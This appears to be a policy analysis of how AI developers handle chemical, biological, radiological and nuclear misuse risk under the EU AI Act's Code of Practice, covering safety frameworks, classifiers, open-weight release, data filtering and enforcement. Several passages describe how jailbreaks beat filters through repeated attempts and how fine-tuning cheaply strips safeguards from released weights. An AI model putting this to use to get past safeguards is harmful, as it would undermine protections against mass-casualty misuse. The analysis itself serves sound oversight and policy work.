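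Meta refused to sign the Code, yet its framework did better than those of xAI and Mistral, which signed the safety chapter. The reviewers credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks and how attackers might use its models. They still wanted measurable thresholds and outside audits.

They found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, so a threshold that has no effect on release would be of little use. The version of its framework that xAI gives the AI Office may contain a fuller procedure.

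The institute advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The Code requires a company to give its framework to the AI Office, and only if it has a model in the systemic-risk class, so a poor public document doesn't prove that Mistral has broken its promises. But customers and researchers can't compare Mistral's CBRN thresholds with those of other providers.

The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. Both companies' policies include commitments on drawing out a model's full capabilities and on how often to test. METR lists eight companies with conditions for halting development, including Microsoft and Meta but not Amazon or xAI. Several companies have revised their policies since, so the comparison is better evidence of their earlier commitments than of their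 current ones.

### What companies have found in their own models

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. "High" is the Preparedness Framework's equivalent of Tier 2, the level at which a model could enable novices to create known threats. OpenAI adopted the rating as a precaution, without direct evidence that a novice could do so with a model's help.

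OpenAI explains in its governance framework that a weak result on a good test can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a strong result doesn't establish that the model has crossed it. A model may answer difficult questions and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory, as the 2025 trial with novices suggested. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may apply the stronger safeguards. The "High" rating is therefore a decision about safeguards and doesn't prove uplift.

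In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model hadn't reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2.

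The two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible because CB-2 is a very demanding threshold. To reach it, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting such a person. A model could save that team months of work and still not reach the threshold.

Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it published the system card. It said it did so to match the threat more closely. The timing illustrates why the Code has providers set their tiers before they judge a model and record their reasons for any change, though it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model.

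A provider can't rely on CB-2 alone to show that it has met the Code. The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers any significant increase in the impact malicious actors can achieve, even if the model can't replace a world-leading expert. If Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, Anthropic had to assess that risk and show that its safeguards made the risk acceptable, whether or not the model reached CB-2.

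### How the safeguards work

The first safeguard is trained into the model. Developers give it examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This refusal training costs little to run because it needs no extra software when someone uses the model. But the model's response depends only on the conversation, where a student's biology question can look the same as an attacker's.

Companies therefore add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that check the conversation. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described a plan with four layers:

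1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to which users.
2. Classifiers read the user's request and the model's answer in real time. The one that reads the answer updates its score with every new word fragment, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.
3. Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A cheap model scans large numbers of them and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.
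4. A response team looks for successful jailbreaks, retrains the classifiers and refers difficult cases to human reviewers.

Google lists similar measures, including account moderation and user verification. OpenAI also uses automated detection, human review and investigations after release.

The third layer has two stages because attackers are rare. Suppose one million conversations about biology include 20 from people planning harm, and a scanner wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 5,000 innocent conversations and at most 20 dangerous ones. A company that closed every flagged account would punish roughly 250 innocent users for each attacker, so it needs a more careful second check.

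Under Anthropic's 2024 plan for vetted access, the company would check whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the work was beneficial before adjusting the safeguards. A university laboratory might pass easily, but an independent researcher or a small company in a country where Anthropic has few contacts might find it much harder, even if the work was just as valuable.

### How well they work, and what they cost

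In early 2025, Anthropic published test results for its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computing. These figures are still relevant because Anthropic promises in its 2026 policy that its classifiers will be "at least as robust" as the original ones.

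A success rate of 4.4% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89

With five attempts, the chance would be about 20%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who fails may fail again for the same reason or may learn from the failure. One success may also yield only part of what an attacker needs. The calculation still shows how account monitoring helps a filter by reducing how many attempts a person gets.

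The 0.38-point figure is also easy to misread because it averages conversations about every subject, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous science. If one conversation in 50 concerned biology or chemistry, and all the additional refusals fell on those, the filters would be refusing an extra 19% of them (0.38 ÷ 0.02), which a working biologist would notice every day. The real share could be much lower. To judge how much the filters hinder medicine, a regulator would need the refusal rate for legitimate biomedical requests, preferably separated by type of user.

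At its upper threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to "an expanded set of potential use cases", which may mean filtering more subjects as models improve. This is a sensible response to the danger from skilled attackers, but their questions are likely to resemble those of professional scientists more closely than a novice's do, so the company will probably depend more on vetting users as its models improve.

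The Code also covers theft of the model's parameters, where Anthropic's standard may fall short. Since May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic explains that its CBRN scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. Signatories to the Code, however, must include insider threats in their security goal, with no exception for sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's compliance framework would therefore need to go further than ASL-3 or explain why the Code's goal allows the exclusion.

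### Is it enough to research nuclear and radiological risks?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from 2023, tracked all four kinds of CBRN threat. In April 2025, OpenAI kept biology and chemistry as a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research categories, which it said could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the updated framework with the Code in November 2025, when the two still differed in how they treated nuclear and radiological risks.

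The 2026 governance framework comes closer to the Code. It defines CBRN risk in almost the same words as Appendix 1.4 and includes all four domains. But the descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI says it will "continue to research and develop threat models" for radiological and nuclear threats.

It gives three reasons. Building a working nuclear weapon takes considerable, classified expertise, the physical barriers are high, and nobody can fully study how such weapons are developed outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to think that a chatbot adds little to the danger of a nuclear weapon. They may well justify a low risk estimate, which the Code allows a provider to reach.

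The reasons OpenAI gives are much weaker grounds for leaving radiological attacks out of the upper tiers. Someone who wants to spread radioactive material doesn't need a nuclear explosion, so most of the obstacles OpenAI lists don't apply. Secrecy doesn't fully excuse a lack of testing either, because the Code suggests using unclassified problems in place of classified ones, and OpenAI already works with government testing bodies.

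OpenAI can fairly argue that it complies with the wording of Measure 4.1, because the Code treats CBRN as one specified risk and doesn't expressly require tiers for each of the four domains. But no improvement in a model's nuclear or radiological capabilities could move it into Tier 2 or Tier 3 as OpenAI describes them. The company would need another way to decide when the nuclear or radiological risk had become unacceptable. Its full framework may contain one. If it doesn't, the AI Office should ask OpenAI to provide one.

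Anthropic narrowed its voluntary policy in a similar way. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a database entry on the October 2024 version, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 2026 thresholds cover only two of these. This matters less for the Code because Anthropic's compliance framework also has tiers for the other two.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

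Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that promise. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but each loses by acting alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

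Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic also expects to meet its own industry-wide standard continuously, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

For novel weapons, Anthropic makes no such prediction. It thinks a developer should be able to show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by misusing or stealing the model, which would probably require security at about the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic is unusually open about the gap between this recommendation and its own commitments. At this threshold, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to advise policymakers on early detection.

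Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if all competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

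Measure 4.2 of the Code doesn't have this gap, because it applies to any model with an unacceptable CBRN risk, even if the signatory has fallen behind its rivals. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has in effect kept a version of the pledge for models it offers in the EU, after dropping it elsewhere. The two versions differ because under the Code Anthropic also decides what counts as acceptable. It could try to define acceptable risk by weighing the model's benefits, as it does in its Risk Reports, but it would have to justify that definition to the AI Office.

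The collective action argument is also weaker under a law than under a voluntary policy. Anthropic's main worry is that others won't follow, but Article 55 binds every provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market, including Meta and the Chinese developers. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. The AI Office has roughly that role in the EU. A company could still fear falling behind rivals that sell only outside the EU.

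The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers' complaints included one about a "moving goalpost".

### Does a competitor's weak model justify fewer safeguards?

Google takes other companies' models into account whenever it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are publicly available with few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security for a model's parameters if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

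Google's explanation resembles Anthropic's. Some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and strict security has costs for innovation.

The approach partly undoes the benefit of Google's fixed baseline. Google measures a model's capabilities against a world without generative AI, so it will notice if the model becomes dangerous. But at the next step, it can discount that danger because a rival's model is dangerous too. In the example of five models that each add 10%, Google would record the full 61% but could still accept the last model because it added only 10% to what was already available.

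The other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, attach conditions. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework update that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If such reasoning plays a major part in a decision by Anthropic, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to raise awareness of the risk.

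The Code lets providers consider competing models' capabilities when analysing a risk, so Google's factor isn't improper in itself. But in July 2026 the AI Office advised keeping such clauses for exceptional circumstances. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, which dates from three months earlier, contains no such limit, so Google could use the clause routinely. To follow the advice, Google would need to add a limit or apply the clause more narrowly than it is written.

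OpenAI's governance framework, written for the Code, has no clause about competitors. Under the framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. These terms are closer to Measure 4.2 than the company's voluntary policy is, which suggests that the Code had some effect on what OpenAI was willing to put in writing.

### How much did the Code change?

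Most of the CBRN work came before the Code's publication in July 2025, and much of it before the first draft of November 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version of its policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its trial framework, which tracks all four CBRN threats |
| May 2024 | Google publishes its first framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic describes its four layers of safeguards |
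| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the second version of its framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 |

The wording of OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 also predates the Code. It matches the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company completed that April. OpenAI first applied the "High" rating a week after the Code appeared, but it used the existing threshold.

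The companies influenced the Code more than it influenced them. When Anthropic announced its support, it said the Code's frameworks "build upon" its own policy. The same thing happened in the United States, where the state proposals that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A provider may therefore find the Code easy to comply with because the drafters started from what the provider was already doing.

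The Code's effect is clearer in other parts of the frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. A year later, its governance framework included harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, though OpenAI called its approach "exploratory". The Code is the most likely reason for the change. OpenAI also made the directors of its Irish company responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU.

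The Code may also have influenced Google's security standard. Earlier versions recommended the second RAND level for models at the CBRN threshold. In April 2026, Google added measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state, the same two groups that the Code requires a security goal to cover. But Google doesn't name the Code as the cause, and the Californian law, which had taken effect in the meantime, could also explain the change. That law probably explains OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion too, since the Code has no equivalent figures.

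Rules that copy existing practice can still matter if companies later want to abandon it. Anthropic said the Californian law would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. About two months after that law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own pledge to pause and gave its reasons. It could do so because the pledge was in a voluntary policy. By signing the Code, it had also promised to proceed only when the risks are acceptable, and that promise remained in place.

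## Can the duty work once others hold or modify the model?

A provider that publishes a model's parameters can still reduce the risk of CBRN misuse, but it has to do nearly all the work before release. Afterwards, it can't refuse a request, close an account or take the model back. Researchers have found ways to build safeguards into the parameters, but they haven't yet shown one that would stop a skilled person with suitable data and a small budget.

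### What a provider gives up by publishing the parameters

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, runs on the user's own computer instead of the provider's. The filters are separate software that the user doesn't have to install, and the provider can't see conversations or suspend accounts. If someone finds a serious weakness after release, the provider can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

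The effects of refusal training stay with a model when someone else obtains it, because the training changes the model's parameters. But anyone who holds the parameters can change them again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after a model's main training have consistently failed within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters to a small batch of text. This is probably because such safeguards teach the model to withhold certain knowledge but don't remove it.

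In the invented example from the Code's risk assessment, the company accepted at most 0.1 added successes, and its hosted model stayed within that limit only because of its safeguards. If the company publishes the model's parameters and the safeguards no longer stop anyone, the model adds 0.4 successes, four times the limit.

To publish a model and stay within its limit, the company would need one that helps attackers less. The model could raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to at most 1.5%, instead of 3%. That means it could raise the chance of passing one stage from 20% to at most 30%, instead of 60%. Whether the company can release a model openly therefore depends on what the model can do without safeguards.

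### What the law requires of an open release

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source release doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from any of the duties. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider, and the upload counts as placing it on the market.

The European Commission doesn't accept a provider's existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exclude its model from the systemic-risk class, though they do count towards the duty to mitigate under Article 55. A developer that had removed all weapons-related biology from its training data would still have to assess CBRN risk, but would be more likely to find the risk acceptable.

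Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be appropriate "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Samwald and colleagues list both the release strategy and removable guardrails as sources of systemic risk. A signatory that publishes a model's parameters therefore can't rely on tests it ran with the filters in place.

The Code suggests holding back the parameters at first. The provider could offer a hosted version for some months, watch how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish the parameters. After publication, it could still monitor public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, as the Code also suggests. This monitoring would reveal far less than the provider's own logs, since someone planning an attack has little reason to discuss it in public.

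A provider could also check who downloads the model. The European Commission accepts user verification even under a licence that counts as free and open-source, provided the verification doesn't discriminate unfairly. But such a licence must let recipients pass the model on, so a check on the first download doesn't cover later copies. Licences may also contain safety terms, such as a ban on dangerous uses, but an attacker would ignore them.

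The duty to assess risk continues after release, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life. If a signatory later finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, but by then it can do little more than stop distributing the model, warn the authorities and help others prepare. Measure 4.2 therefore matters most when the provider is deciding whether to release the parameters. A signatory shouldn't release them if it would find the model's risk unacceptable without safeguards.

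That result has a drawback. O'Brien and colleagues credit open models with greater transparency, wider research and less concentration of power. Outside scientists can examine an open model without the developer's permission and may find dangers the developer missed. The Code doesn't prohibit open release, and a provider could publish a less capable model while hosting its best one. But if providers set strict CBRN limits, the most capable models may stay closed for longer.

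### Weaker models and the duty to prevent theft

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 of the Code, on protection against theft, if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one available for free.

A company whose hosted model is weaker than an open rival is exempt from the Code's anti-theft measures, but it must still assess CBRN risk and maintain appropriate filters and other safeguards.

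More models become exempt from Commitment 6 as open models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months overall. On that estimate, a company that launched the leading closed model in January could expect an open model of similar capability around May. Once a more capable open model followed, the company would no longer have to protect the January model under the commitment. O'Brien and colleagues cited earlier research that put the gap at six to twelve months, but the estimates may use different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that the gap has narrowed.

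The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose an open model is better at programming and mathematics, but its developer filtered dangerous biology from the training data. A closed model that is weaker overall could still be more useful to someone planning a biological attack. If the closed model's developer compared only general ability, it could drop its protection for the model such an attacker would most want to steal.

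A better reading would compare the capabilities relevant to each risk. The Code supports this reading because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, with no exemption of this kind. A company that removed all protection would have to convince the AI Office that none was needed.

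The exemption also means that if a company outside the Code publishes a very capable model, signatories with weaker models no longer have to protect theirs from theft. Some companies' frameworks contain similar marginal-risk clauses. Relaxing theft protection on these grounds is easier to defend than relaxing filters, because people who couldn't run a large model themselves can still use a hosted one without filters.

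### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Companies often adapt a model by training it further, for example on legal documents or customer-service conversations. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

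Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company modifying that model would meet the test only if it used more than a third of that compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would mean training the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens. It would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk, and would have to notify the Commission and carry out its own CBRN assessment.

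If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission reasons that a change this large may alter the risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. This implies that the original provider should normally foresee the effects of smaller changes, which fits the Code's requirement that safeguards withstand further training. Leaving the duty with the original provider after smaller changes also keeps it with the company that knows most about the model, and spares thousands of small firms from studying weapons risks when they adapt a chatbot for their customers.

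For CBRN, though, the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change matters. The longest retraining test that O'Brien and colleagues ran used only about one eighteen-hundredth as much text as the model's original training. The Commission's limit of one third would be some 600 times higher. Someone could make a model considerably more dangerous and republish it while staying far below that limit.

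The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and its underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. It would first have to show that the person supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity, which a hobbyist who posts it for free may not have done. An attacker who alters a copy for his own use places nothing on the market, so he isn't a provider on any reading, and the rule was unlikely to stop him anyway.

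Some providers let customers train a hosted model further without giving them a copy. The European Commission regards control over the parameters as an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider has made the modification. These providers can inspect the customer's training data and test the modified model, so there is a good case for leaving the duty with them.

A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If a foreign developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, a business that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the business would take on the CBRN duties even though it had no say in the model's training. Its most realistic choices might be to offer the model only as a filtered service or to use a different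 model.

### Safeguards that stay in the parameters

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the training data. Further training can uncover knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it from scratch.

The main study of this approach is by O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions without documents on potentially dangerous biology.

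The filter first used a keyword search to flag documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A small classifier then selected which of those to remove, so that ordinary biology texts could stay. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

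The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions meant to indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge. Many questions in the original test were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from chance, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers. The filtered models did about as well as chance in that format, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

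Next, they tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the later-added safeguards. This is useful because a company that adapts an open model for an innocent purpose could otherwise weaken its protection by accident.

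The safeguard is still cheap to overcome in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already had suitable text. The true cost may be higher, since O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood 10,000 steps. But most attackers could afford even ten times the estimate.

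Obtaining the right training text may be harder than obtaining the computing power. The fairly harmless test questions and related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The attacker would also need some skill in training models, which many people with a grievance lack. These obstacles protect the public only until someone overcomes them, because one skilled person could share an altered model with many unskilled people.

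More thorough filtering also wouldn't stop a model from using information it is given later. A filtered model did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search tool could use knowledge it had never learned. They reply that a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model. That is fair, although a model might still help someone understand the passage. Combining filtering with a safeguard added later made the models less able to use such passages, but no combination they tested withstood every attack.

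On a hosted service, the same limit could be useful. A provider could train a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted scientific library only for vetted researchers. A vaccine laboratory would get the help it needed, and other users would have a model without that knowledge.

Other researchers have tried to make filtering more precise or more durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth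 of the computing.

Filtering was also more effective in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger than those tested. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the worry that a model with no knowledge of a subject couldn't recognise a request it ought to refuse.

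In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents as negative examples, adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and restoring its grasp of medical papers took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. Yet this was only about two million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the original training text. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

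The results for specialised biological models are similar. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and found that performance on viral proteins fell, with little effect on other proteins. Further training restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most about $80, even for the largest model.

None of these studies tested a model close to the systemic-risk class. Training the models in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, or learn it from less text. But trends in the smaller models suggest that filtering might be more durable at that scale. Several leading developers have reported filtering their training data, but as of 2025 none had published precise details of what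 they removed or how well it worked. The AI Office could ask for those details when it reviews a Model Report.

On present evidence, a provider could reasonably count filtering as protection against beginners who work alone, but not against a skilled group. It would also need to allow for a skilled person helping the beginners. If a model's risk is acceptable only while filtering works, the provider should leave a very large safety margin or keep the parameters private.

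### Would it be better to stop misuse elsewhere?

Some critics think the model is the wrong place to prevent misuse. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of this argument in 2024. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud. They concluded that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in the filters that email services already use.

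The argument also applies to CBRN. A student and an attacker may ask the same question about a disease, but an attacker eventually has to obtain materials and equipment, and the suppliers can see what he orders. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned from an open model, a foreign chatbot or a textbook.

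In December 2025, the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The approach resembles the EU's rules on explosives precursors. Until such a law applies, screening depends largely on what suppliers choose to do.

Screening DNA orders can't replace the provider's duty, because it covers only biological attacks that require such an order. Chemical and radiological attacks depend on other materials with their own controls. Physical checks also come late in an attacker's preparations, whereas a hosted model's provider may notice a worrying series of requests much earlier.

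Account monitoring and user vetting also give that provider more context than the email example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for open-weight models, whose providers cannot see how people use them after downloading them.

Measures at different points can also reinforce each other. Suppose in the invented example that order screening halves an attacker's chance of passing one stage, whether or not he has the model. The table shows the expected successes from 20 attempts, assuming the measures work independently.

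| Measures | Expected successes | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Order screening only | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model safeguards that work for 80% of attempts | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Either measure alone roughly halves the number of successful attacks, and using both cuts it to about a quarter. Screening also prevents some attacks that would have succeeded without the model, which no safeguard in the model can do.

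Moving the duty downstream would also require new law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. They also warn of a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is divided among so many developers and users that providers' disclosures can't make up for it. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on an open model usually has no CBRN duty under the Act and would rarely have the expertise to carry one out.

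Only the original provider can choose the data for the main training run, test the model before anyone else has it and decide whether to publish the parameters. Once the parameters are public and someone has removed the safeguards, the best result these two measures can achieve is the one in the second row of the table. Each capable model that a provider releases therefore strengthens the case for physical checks, such as screening by DNA suppliers.

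## How is the duty enforced, and what has the AI Office done so far?

The European Commission enforces Article 55 through the AI Office, which can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. By early December 2026, the Office was publicly known to have used only its power to demand information, and none of the questions that had become public concerned CBRN.

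### From questions to fines

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" are the Office's "first tool of choice", and it may use formal powers where these are not sufficient. The Office has held these informal talks since 2025, so it would probably raise a weak CBRN assessment with the provider in a meeting first.

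Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to an article on Mondaq. The AI Office could, for example, ask for the test results behind a company's claim that its filters stop 80% of attackers.

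Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk even if the provider's paperwork is complete. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lists the kinds of access the Office can demand, including access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Testers can get as much access as the provider's own staff have, or more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Confidentiality matters for CBRN evaluations because a provider that saw the test questions could train its next model on them, and some of the questions might be dangerous to circulate.

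Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 93(1)(b), it can demand mitigation measures only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Office therefore has to test the model before using this power to order better biology filters, even if it finds the Model Report unconvincing. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding.

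Testing takes time, and the model may already be in use. The implementing act allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, in particular to keep a model off the market. The Commission needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent reason to act, such as a threat of serious harm to health. This power partly makes up for the lack of approval before release, but only if the Office finds the problem in time.

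Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access for an evaluation, so a provider can be fined as much for hiding a bad CBRN test as for the failure the test revealed. The Act's overall maximum of 7%, cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), is for banned AI practices.

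A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, it can send the Commission a qualified alert. The Commission may then use any of its powers, but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. For example, a panel member who found that a new model gave serious help with a biological weapon could alert the rest of the panel and later help test the model.

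### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

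There were two sets of questions. One covered how companies secure their models, use independent outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but The Star and Borak give that number as the total for both sets. Their version fits Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's October count of about ten companies for safety and twenty for copyright.

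Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead, because companies don't have to answer the "simple" requests that Mondaq describes. Those requests concern AI systems, while requests about models under Article 91 are binding. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that every company had replied by 9 November, when Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Office was analysing the answers.

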